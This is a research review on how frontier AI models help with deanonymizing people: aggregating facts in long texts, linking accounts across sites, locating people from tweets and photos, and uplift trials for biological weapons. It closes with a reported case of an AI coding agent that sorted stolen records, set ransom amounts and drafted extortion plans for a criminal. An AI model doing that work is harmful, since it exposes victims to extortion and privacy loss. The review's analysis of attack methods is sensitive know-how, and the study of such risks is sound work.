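The best models can now find one fact in a long text fairly easily, but combining many facts is harder for them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this, in part with long lists of short texts, such as reviews or messages, each with a date and a user number. A model might have to identify the most common category, or determine whether a certain kind of message became more frequent after a given date. Each text is easy to classify, but the answer can depend on nearly all of them.

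Sandlund gave GPT-5.4 whole documents to read. On an older test that mostly involves finding things, it scored about 95% whether the document had 10,000 tokens or 320,000. On OOLONG, its score fell from 72% to 48% over the same range. The OOLONG scores are approximate because there were only 30 questions at each length.

Splitting up the work helps. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) compares ways of using the same model, GPT-5, on 199 OOLONG questions. The first three scores come from earlier work by other researchers.

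| How GPT-5 worked | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the whole document at once | 59.2% |
| Called models on pieces of it | 64.4% |
| Worked as a single coding agent | 71.8% |
| Wrote scripts that started many agents, each with its own tools | 81.4% |

The last method scored 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5. These averages include many short documents. On the longest, at 4 million tokens, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77% and GPT-5 scored 67%. Both models are from 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better.

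Counting was a weak point, with GPT-5 scoring 69% on questions whose answer is a number. OOLONG gives partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer that is off by one earns 0.75 and one that is off by ten earns about 0.06. Either answer would be good enough for an attacker who wants to know roughly how many people in a chat group are in debt, so these scores understate how useful the model would be for that purpose. The errors would matter more to an attacker who needs a complete list of names.

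Linking records is harder still, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of records: 100 records make 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. Singhal and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 22 tasks and tested it on texts of increasing length. As the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the work grows in proportion to the text's length, such as finding a fact, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks where it grows faster, such as finding every contradiction.

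Performance here also depends heavily on how the model works through the data. On a version of OOLONG that asks for pairs, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read everything at once. Zhang and colleagues raised this to between 58 and 76 by letting it write code and call other models. When it could write code but not call other models, it scored 44. An index of embeddings is another way to avoid comparing every pair, but it misses true matches that the search ranks too low.

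### What goes wrong

When four models were tested on long texts, most of their difficulty lay in finding the relevant items and combining them, rather than in small misreadings that added up. Bertsch and colleagues gave the models the correct category for every item, and their scores rose by only about 1 to 11 points.

Sometimes a model gives no answer. On documents of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 45% of the questions because it used up its allowance on reasoning. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and often responded that the task was impossible, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, but GPT-5 answered more of the full set correctly, about 37% compared with 17%. An attacker can at least see these failures and divide the work differently.

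Dividing the work can cause new errors. Another part of OOLONG uses transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, in which players interrupt each other and return to earlier events. When Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5 search these transcripts for relevant lines, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read them in full. Intercepted chats probably pose a similar problem, since a message such as "same place as last time" means little without the messages before it.

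Models can also invent details. In one of their example programs, Zhang and colleagues guard against this by having models copy out the evidence for each form entry. The program then deletes any entry without evidence. This catches pure inventions, but not wrong conclusions from real evidence. In Anthropic's test on tweets, one user's memorial post included their grandmother's surname. Two models searched for the surname, found the area where the family lived, and placed the user 87 to 95 kilometres from their home.

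A correct answer may also rest on very little evidence. For 135 of the users in that test, at least one model guessed a location within a kilometre of home, but Anthropic judged 23 of these to be mostly lucky guesses, because the model had named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby. Somebody has to check the reasoning to tell a lucky guess from a sound one, as Lermen and colleagues did by hand for the interviewed scientists.

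## How do frontier models compare with older methods on the same task?

A model that can read posts and weigh clues should identify more people than older software does. Researchers have to test both methods on the same people to measure the difference.

Early work with language models tested only part of what an attacker must do to identify someone from their posts. In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues found that models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from posts with high accuracy, but an attacker who knows that a writer is a nurse in a certain city still doesn't know her name. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du and colleagues used agents to infer traits from posts, then searched LinkedIn for people who had them. When they repeated the searches with traits extracted by simpler methods, many more people fitted each description.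 This showed that better trait extraction narrows the search, but it did not show how often an attacker would identify the right person.

### Agents on the open web

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues directly compared frontier models with older methods on the same task. Their web-searching agents did better on the 338 Hacker News users than on two smaller groups from Reddit.

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision | Recall |
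|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% | 52% |
| Reddit users asking for career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 25% |

The career group was probably harder because many of its members wrote about software jobs in general terms. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, little remained about particular employers or projects.

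This test did not include an older program. The agents also relied on a commercial search engine whose workings are secret, so Lermen and colleagues could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

### The closed test

They therefore ran a second test in which every method searched the same fixed list. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Everyone had an account on the list. The three main methods were:

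1. The adapted Netflix method. It compares people on 332 yes-or-no attributes.
2. Embedding search. A program finds the account whose summary has the closest embedding.
3. Embedding search with reasoning. A model reads the 100 closest accounts and picks one or none. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then checks the choice and states how confident it is.

The table shows the share of the 987 people each method found when the researchers set its confidence threshold for a given precision.

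| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search with reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, that is one person for the Netflix method, about 43 for embedding search and about 445 with reasoning.

The second and third methods use the same summaries and the same index, so the rise in recall from 4.4% to 45.1% comes from the models that read the shortlist. Those models both choose a candidate and rate how far the choice can be trusted. With embedding search, the only measure of confidence is the gap between the two best similarity scores, which is a poor guide. Reasoning therefore helped most where the attacker could tolerate the fewest mistakes, multiplying recall by ten at 99% precision but only by two at 90%.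 Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made a clear difference only at 99%, where it raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%.

The Netflix method had the same weakness, but worse. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but it gave no reliable way to distinguish these matches from wrong ones, so nearly all the correct matches were lost when the researchers required high precision.

The gap between the Netflix method and embedding search is harder to interpret, because the two use different descriptions of users and different ways of comparing them. The Netflix method also relied on AI in this test. Hacker News has no table of its users' skills and employers, so Lermen and colleagues had a language model read the posts and fill in the 332 attributes. An attacker in 2015 would have needed people or keyword lists to do that.

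### The Reddit tests

Few people publish links between their accounts, so Lermen and colleagues made larger tests by dividing the posts of single Reddit users.

The first comparison used 9,781 people who had discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in smaller, more specialised ones. Each method had to match a person's posts in the main forum to the same person's posts elsewhere. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed the Netflix method for a similar task, and Lermen and colleagues gave both methods the same titles, dates and estimated ratings. The comparison may not be entirely even, because in Lermen and colleagues' illustration of their method the model also compares remarks about a scene, which the Netflix method cannot use. At 99% precision, the model found 2.8% of people and the Netflix method found none.

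Both scores are low partly because there was little to match. On average, a person had mentioned only 2.5 films in both places, and nearly half had just one in common. At 90% precision, the model's recall was 3.1% for people with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

The second test used the Reddit histories split by time, where the Netflix method had only lists of communities to compare.

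| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Model also picks from the 15 closest | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Model also ranks the matches by plausibility | 67.3% | 38.4% |

This ablation measures separately the two steps that the LinkedIn test combined. At 99% precision, using a model to choose from the shortlist added about 4 points, and using one to rank the finished matches added another 18. So in this test, the model helped mainly by identifying which matches an attacker could rely on.

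### Larger pools and people with no match

A real platform may have millions of users. To see how the attack would scale, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes. As the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2% with reasoning, and from 47.6% to 26.6% for embedding search alone. With reasoning, the results roughly follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

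recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of accounts)

Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers recall by about 9 percentage points. The formula gives 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million, though both are far outside the range the researchers tested. The results at the highest precision are also uncertain, because the paper gives two different recall figures for the full pool at 99% precision, 33.0% in its discussion of pool size and 45.1% in its main table.

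An attacker also cannot know whether a given person has a second account at all. If few people do, false matches can outnumber true ones, as they did in the search for terrorists among millions. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = πT ÷ [πT + πM + (1 − π)F]

where π is the share of people who have a match, T is the share of those people whom the attack identifies correctly, M is the share of them whom it matches to someone else, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway.

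Using 5,000 further Reddit users who had no match, Lermen and colleagues estimated that the attack would still find at least 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. With π = 0.0001 and T = 0.09, πT is 0.000009. For 90% precision, wrong answers can add at most a ninth of that, so F must be no more than about one in a million. If the attack had wrongly named someone for just one of the 5,000 people, F would have been 0.0002 and precision about 4%. The estimate therefore depends on the attack having made no such mistake in 5,000 attempts, which is far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million. They acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

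### Was the older method a fair rival?

The people in the LinkedIn test, like those the agents looked for, had made their names public. The researchers removed direct identifiers from the Hacker News profiles but kept universities, named colleagues and local businesses, which someone trying to hide might also have left out. These details probably raised the scores of all the methods, though not equally, because a mention of a local café can help a model that reads it but not a program that has no data field for cafés.

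A more serious problem is that Lermen and colleagues did not test a stylometric program, which identifies authors by their writing habits. Researchers had spent years on stylometry before frontier models, so an attacker who wanted to match texts would not have had to rely on 332 attributes or a list of communities. A stylometric program might have been little use on LinkedIn profiles, which mostly list jobs and schools, but it would have suited the Reddit tests well.

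Earlier results suggest that such a rival would have scored far above 0.1%. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues compared anonymous writing with samples from 100,000 authors. According to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post about the research, their program named the right author 20% of the time. When it gave only high-confidence answers, over 80% of them were right, and it still identified 10% of authors.

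*Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (2015), published under the joke names Tweeter, Yelper and Flickerer, matched accounts across websites by writing style. When its program searched 100,000 Twitter accounts for the same person, its first guess was right for 54% of people when it started from their captions on the photo site Flickr, and for 18% when it started from their Yelp reviews. The tests covered only 299 people from Flickr and 153 from Yelp, and excluded anyone who had written fewer than 1,000 words on either of the sites being matched.

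The most comparable older method for the Reddit tests is a neural network from *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking* (Khan, Fleming and colleagues, 2021), which was trained on 300 million Reddit posts by a million users to give similar embeddings to posts by the same author. Given 16 posts, it ranked the right match in the top 8 of 111,396 candidates for 76.5% of people, or 51.2% when it used only the text, without the hour or community. The embeddings in Lermen and colleagues' test ranked the right person in the top 15 of 10,000 for about 80%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Lermen and colleagues made their task harder by leaving a year between the two halves of each person's comments, but easier by having at least 100 comments in each half. Still, a specialised program could already produce a good shortlist in 2021.

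The network was much worse at deciding whether two accounts belonged to the same person. In another test, Khan and colleagues compared long-standing accounts with 5,000 others, using only four posts from each of the 5,000. When they set the threshold so that both kinds of error were equally common, the network missed 13% of true matches and accepted 13% of false ones. That would mean accepting about 660 wrong accounts for each person sought. The network did better with more posts, but its weakness is in the step where language models helped most in 2026. An attacker could use a trained network to make the shortlist and a language model to judge it. Lermen and colleagues suggest combining stylometry with their method in future work.

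### Later tests with other kinds of text

Studies of other kinds of text show that a language model's advantage depends on what people have written. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to work out who wrote anonymous chatbot conversations by comparing them with earlier conversations from known users. In the larger of their two collections, the typical conversation had only 45 words from the user. They compared modern embeddings with an old stylometric technique that counts four-character sequences, such as "nigh" and "ight" in "night".

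Embeddings did better on conversations with coding assistants. They correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 known programmers, while wrongly accepting up to 10% of the people who were not on file. On general chatbot conversations, the figure was only about 10% at the same rate of false alarms. When Pham and colleagues allowed fewer false alarms, counting characters matched or slightly beat the embeddings. Their early attempts to have a language model reconsider the matches did not improve the results, although this step had produced the largest gains for Lermen and colleagues. One possible reason is that a short question, such as one about a spreadsheet, contains no clues for a model to reason about.

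When an article's topic offers few clues to who wrote it, models may need the older measurements of writing style. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had GPT-4.1 judge whether a particular journalist had written a news article. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). Half of the articles were by the journalist, so random guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.500. Adding measurements such as average sentence length and the number of punctuation marks raised its score to between 0.619 and 0.645. The older technique therefore accounted for all of the improvement, though GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models may recognize style better.

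The same study shows how much an attacker gains from having the right data. When Zhang and Zhang had the agent search the web for 20 people who might have written an article, the real author was among them in 1.2% of cases, compared with 78.1% when the agent had a prepared database of journalists and their work. The web-searching agents that found so many Hacker News users had an advantage because those users had detailed public careers.

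Few studies compare models with people. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed 20 graduate researchers the titles and abstracts of scientific papers, with five possible authors for each. The researchers picked the right author 11% of the time, while the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B was right 42% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance, and the human score is too low to be a sensible baseline for the nearly fourfold improvement that Gloire and Mitra report. The researchers also saw only machine-learning papers, while the model's score covers many fields. Results got worse when a second model reviewed the first one's answers, probably because an abstract contains too little evidence for further thought to help.

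### Finding where people are

Anthropic tested a wider range of tasks in September 2026, including some that intelligence analysts do when looking for a person. In the first test, models had to work out which WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook accounts belonged to the same people. A model had written all the posts as if they came from activists in imaginary protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Claude Mythos Preview did best across the 200 tasks. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the evidence was thin or the imaginary activists were careful.

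Anthropic says that the artificial posts are sometimes repetitive and unnatural, and that the scores are more useful for ranking models than for predicting their performance on real accounts. The test included no older software. The human comparison, about 11 minutes for the model against two and a half hours of reading, is an estimate based on a reading speed of about 250 words a minute. No analyst did the task, so the test shows that the model was faster than a person could be, but not whether it was as accurate.

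The other two tests used real material. In one, models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without any tools. In the other, they had to work out where each of 1,697 people in the United States lived from a week of that person's tweets, and they could search the web. The median error is the distance that half of the guesses fall within.

| Model | Photos: median error | Photos placed within 1 km | Tweets: median error |
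|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | – | – | 31.0 km |

Anthropic had no human scores on the same photographs, so it used results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View scene is. The median error was 151 km for the top 0.01% of players and 1,714 km for players in the much lower Gold Division. On that basis, Anthropic believes the best models are approaching superhuman ability with outdoor photographs.

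The two tasks differ in ways that could favour either side. Players could turn and move around the scene, while the models saw one still image. But much of Street View is ordinary road, whereas people tend to photograph places that are easier to recognise. Neither group worked as an investigator would, with maps, reverse image search and plenty of time. The models may well be better than the best players, but confirming that would require testing both on the same photographs.

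### An older test of the same kind

The tweets come from GeoText, a 2010 collection that researchers were using to test location software long before frontier models existed. Anthropic compares its models with a rule that always guesses New York City, a baseline that nobody trying to find a person would use. The rule's median error is 727 km, 36 times that of Mythos Preview.

Older programs did much better than that. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) cites a 2012 method that located people in the continental United States from their text alone, with a median error of 120 km. That figure may come from a different set of tweets. If the method did equally well on GeoText, Mythos Preview's improvement over older methods would be about sixfold rather than 36-fold.

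Some programs also used the network of who mentioned whom, since people often write to others who live nearby. *Twitter User Geolocation Using a Unified Text and Network Prediction Model* (2015) found that this worked better than text alone on GeoText. Ignoring celebrities, whom people everywhere mention, then cut the median error by 47%. Anthropic's models worked from each person's own posts, without this network, which had been one of the best sources of evidence.

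Even scores on the same tweets would not be strictly comparable, because the researchers defined the right answer differently. *Exploiting Text and Network Context for Geolocation of Social Media Users* (2015), like other work of that period, used the place where a person sent their first tweet. Anthropic used the centre of the small area where the person sent the most tweets. If someone's first tweet came from an airport, the older test would count a correct guess of their home as an error.

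The older programs also had to be trained on thousands of other users with known locations. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* warns that such programs can look more accurate than they are, because the test users come from the same biased sample as the training users. Anthropic's models needed no such examples. GeoText might still have been in their training data, so Anthropic gave them 185 of its pseudonyms without any posts. None did better than always guessing New York, so they had probably not memorised the answers.

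Much of the reading was easy, since 95 of the 135 people whom at least one model placed within a kilometre of home had named something like a street, a venue or a student hall. A list of place names and a keyword search might have located some of these people. Anthropic thinks its restrictions, such as blocking searches for a tweet's exact words, may have limited the models and made them look more alike than they are.

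### Which sense of "new" the results support

Most of the results support the claim that AI makes old tasks possible at a new scale, which fits Lermen and colleagues' view that the gain is mainly in cost. If an agency had done their LinkedIn test by hand, spending ten minutes on each of the 89,000 accounts, the reading alone would have taken one person more than seven working years. A government could have paid for that, but probably would not have for only 987 forum users. How much AI improves on older software is less certain, because the tests did not include the strongest older programs.

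The location tests suggest that AI also makes some tasks possible for attackers who could not do them before. In 2015, locating people from their tweets required a large set of users with known locations and someone who could train a program on it. An attacker with a current model needs only the tweets and a written request. Keeping the best models away from attackers would not change this much, since Kimi K3's median error on the tweets was only about 6 km larger than Mythos Preview's. However, Anthropic says its tests do not measure uplift directly. The models worked alone, so the scores do not show how well an untrained person would do with one.

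Only the photograph results support the claim that AI can do something nobody could do before, and that support is weak until people and models are tested on the same images. In the matching tests, 99% precision was new for software, at least compared with the programs that Lermen and colleagues tried, but they did not measure how precise a careful human investigator would have been.

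## Do people with AI do better than people with a search engine?

To measure how much people gain from using a model, researchers give the same task to two groups, one with the internet and the other with the internet plus AI. These trials help test a common response to warnings about AI, that a chatbot is only a better search engine. OpenAI said in 2024 that information about biological threats was "relatively easy" to find online without AI, according to The Decoder. AI could still help, because many people can't find the right page or don't know what to do with it.

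The best-known trials concern biological and similar weapons, which AI companies and governments count among the most important risks to study.

### How a trial isolates the model's effect

Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, so skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. Both groups can use a search engine, but only one can also use AI, so the difference in their scores should reflect AI's uplift over search. Depending on the task, experts grade a written plan, a program marks answers right or wrong, or a laboratory tests what people made. The graders should not know which group produced the work.

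The comparison group has to go without AI, which is harder to arrange now that search engines show AI-written answers above their results. If people in that group secretly use AI, the trial will understate how much AI helps.

When the outcome is success or failure, the usual measure is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, the same ratio as U. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Researchers report the ratio with a 95% interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, and a P value, how often chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to AI. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if P is below 0.05. A P value above 0.05 does not show that AI made no difference, especially in a small trial.

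### The first trials

RAND ran one of the earliest studies, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Small teams planned a biological attack on paper. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) review the study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and say it involved 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable than those made without it (P = 0.64), and RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

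OpenAI had 100 people, some biology experts and some students, work alone to find the information a given scenario required. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the company reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) described objections to a statistical correction that changed which of OpenAI's results counted as significant. Researchers usually make such corrections to avoid mistaking luck for a real effect when they compare many things at once. With ten comparisons, a common method requires P below 0.005 instead of 0.05, which also makes a real effect easier to miss. Walsh added that the experiment tested whether people could find information, not whether they could create a threat.

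### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of practical work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them how to do the tasks. One group of 77 could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Four of those 76 admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

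The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

| Outcome | Success with AI ÷ success without | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.759 |
| Core task: cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Core task: molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.752 |
| Core task: virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.192 |
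| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.290 |
| Using a pipette accurately | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.329 |

The first interval is very wide. The data are consistent with an AI model cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so this result is weaker evidence than a P value of 0.025 would normally be.

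People with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people completed the step with AI than with a search engine. These 21 results are not independent, since anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the fourth. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more tentative than the main result.

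The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its designers had expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters, whom the researchers surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the tasks, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a success rate of about 12% with AI) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%). A very large effect is unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

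### Trials on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported large gains with models of the same generation. The researchers gave novices difficult biology questions and programming problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They randomly assigned 47 people with scientific or technical training to work either with or without AI. Another ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two.

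With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. The gain is still large, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets of tasks. On a test of practical virology, novices averaged 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts with only the internet averaged 0.222. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and some might have done better with more time.

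Studies of written attack plans have had less consistent results. Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with limited technical knowledge to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had a search engine and others had an unreleased AI model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had. The researchers counted a gain only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the gain for radiological plans met this standard. The developer then added safeguards and tested the model again.

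For chemical weapons, the graders rated the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's in 69% of cases, but the plans did not improve enough to count. A model can give impressive answers without much uplift if people can do about as well with a search engine. In the test of revision, people revised their plans on a second day with AI, but nobody spent a second day revising with search alone, so the extra time could account for some of the improvement.

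Trials with models from late 2026 are only beginning to appear. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans using either Beam or Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the trial can help show whether Beam adds to the help people can already get from another model, but not whether either model is better than a search engine. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

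| Trial | People | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | Written plans | No significant gain |
| OpenAI | 100 experts and students | GPT-4 | Finding information | Mild gain at most, inconclusive |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly mid-2025 | Questions and programming | About 17% accuracy with AI, 5% without |
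| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | One unreleased model | Written plans | Gain for one of four weapon types |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of novices | Beam and Kimi K3 | Written plans | No significant difference between the models |

### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between the results of the two February 2026 trials comes from their different tasks. Participants in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' trial only had to give correct answers, whereas the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial also had to carry out the work by hand. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching than by reading. Biologists call this kind of practical skill tacit knowledge.

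Poor advice also held people back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the cloning task, which began with choosing materials, a step that needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had ordered extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had started their last attempt with materials and a method that could work, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%.

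Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. They base this on their own laboratory experience, not on a trial. Hong's results give the argument some support, since more than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for novices.

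Newer models might produce a different result. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the novices, and handled badly written questions better. They compared the models' advice, so their findings don't show how many more people would have finished with the newer models. Trials take too long to keep up with new models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI and helped with Hong's trial, reports that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether faster automated tests still predict what people can do.

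The novices may also have used the models badly. In most of Zhang, Knight and colleagues' tests, the best model alone scored higher than people with AI help. On a molecular biology test, the model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. People did better than the models on general exam questions, but some of these were online in full and a few participants found them. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

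Experts might gain more than novices from the same model, because they can ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. But they also have less to learn. METR expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, partly because new research has no agreed measure of success.

AI may increase risk by less than it increases people's success in a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of Hong's trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

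### How much of the gain is better searching?

In one exception to their other results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that AI made no significant difference on a long virology task where everyone received the scientific paper that described the method. People with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582. The researchers suspect that AI had less to offer because nobody had to look for the paper. If they are right, some of the gain on other tasks came from finding the right source, which a better search engine would also do.

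But this was one task. The models also did not receive the paper, some of them refused to answer, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

Other results from the same study are hard to explain by search alone. AI made people 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error in their work, though this estimate comes from an AI program that classified their answers and has a wide interval (6 to 67 points). Models working alone also answered many of the questions correctly, whereas a person using a search engine would have had to read the pages and work out the answer. The claim is therefore at best incomplete for novices answering hard questions at a computer. The laboratory trial was too small to show whether AI added anything to search.

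### From biology to large collections of data

None of these trials asked people to sort thousands of private messages or match accounts across websites. That work needs no laboratory skill, so the result from Hong's laboratory is a poor guide to how much AI would help with it. The computer-based biology tasks are closer to data analysis, but most have a short, definite answer, whereas an attacker with a large set of leaked data may not know what to ask.

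The comparison with a search engine is also less informative here. A search engine can help someone find public posts, but it cannot search private messages it has never indexed, like those in the Syrian case. A trial that gave the comparison group only a search engine would overstate what AI adds to the tools attackers already have.

The scoring would need to change as well. The biology trials mostly measure whether a person can do a task at all, so they are good tests of whether AI gives an attacker a new ability. To test whether AI lets an attacker work at a new scale, researchers would have to count how many correct and incorrect matches each person makes in a day. They might also need a third group in which the model works alone. If a novice's choices make the result worse, as they seem to have done in several of the biology tests, a trial of assisted novices would understate what an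 attacker could achieve by leaving the work to an AI agent.

Trials in cyber security could come closer to this kind of work, because the whole task happens on a computer. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one novice who used an AI agent on practice hacking challenges. The study began in late 2024 and had no comparison group, so it cannot measure uplift, though it can describe how a beginner learns with AI. *Beyond Automation* (2026), on how language models change penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), cites studies of people working with models to reverse-engineer software and to monitor networks for attacks. Both tasks involve searching large amounts of material for the few parts that matter.

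## What do recorded attacks and surveillance operations show?

Attackers have used AI models for work that the trials left out, such as sorting stolen files and profiling people from what they write. Most of the public record comes from the models' developers, who can see what an attacker asked a model to do but seldom how the attacker would have managed without it. Still, many published cases contain enough detail to estimate how much of the work older software or a few more staff could have done.

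### Sorting stolen files

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. It helped the criminal to know which files would do the most damage if published, whereas a gang that locks its victims' files can demand money without knowing what is in them.

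Claude extracted thousands of personal, financial and medical records and organised them by how they could make money. It analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The ransoms ranged from $75,000 to, occasionally, more than $500,000. For some victims it wrote a "profit plan" with several options, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals or threatening individual donors. The ransom notes cited the victims' financial figures and the regulations that applied to their industries.

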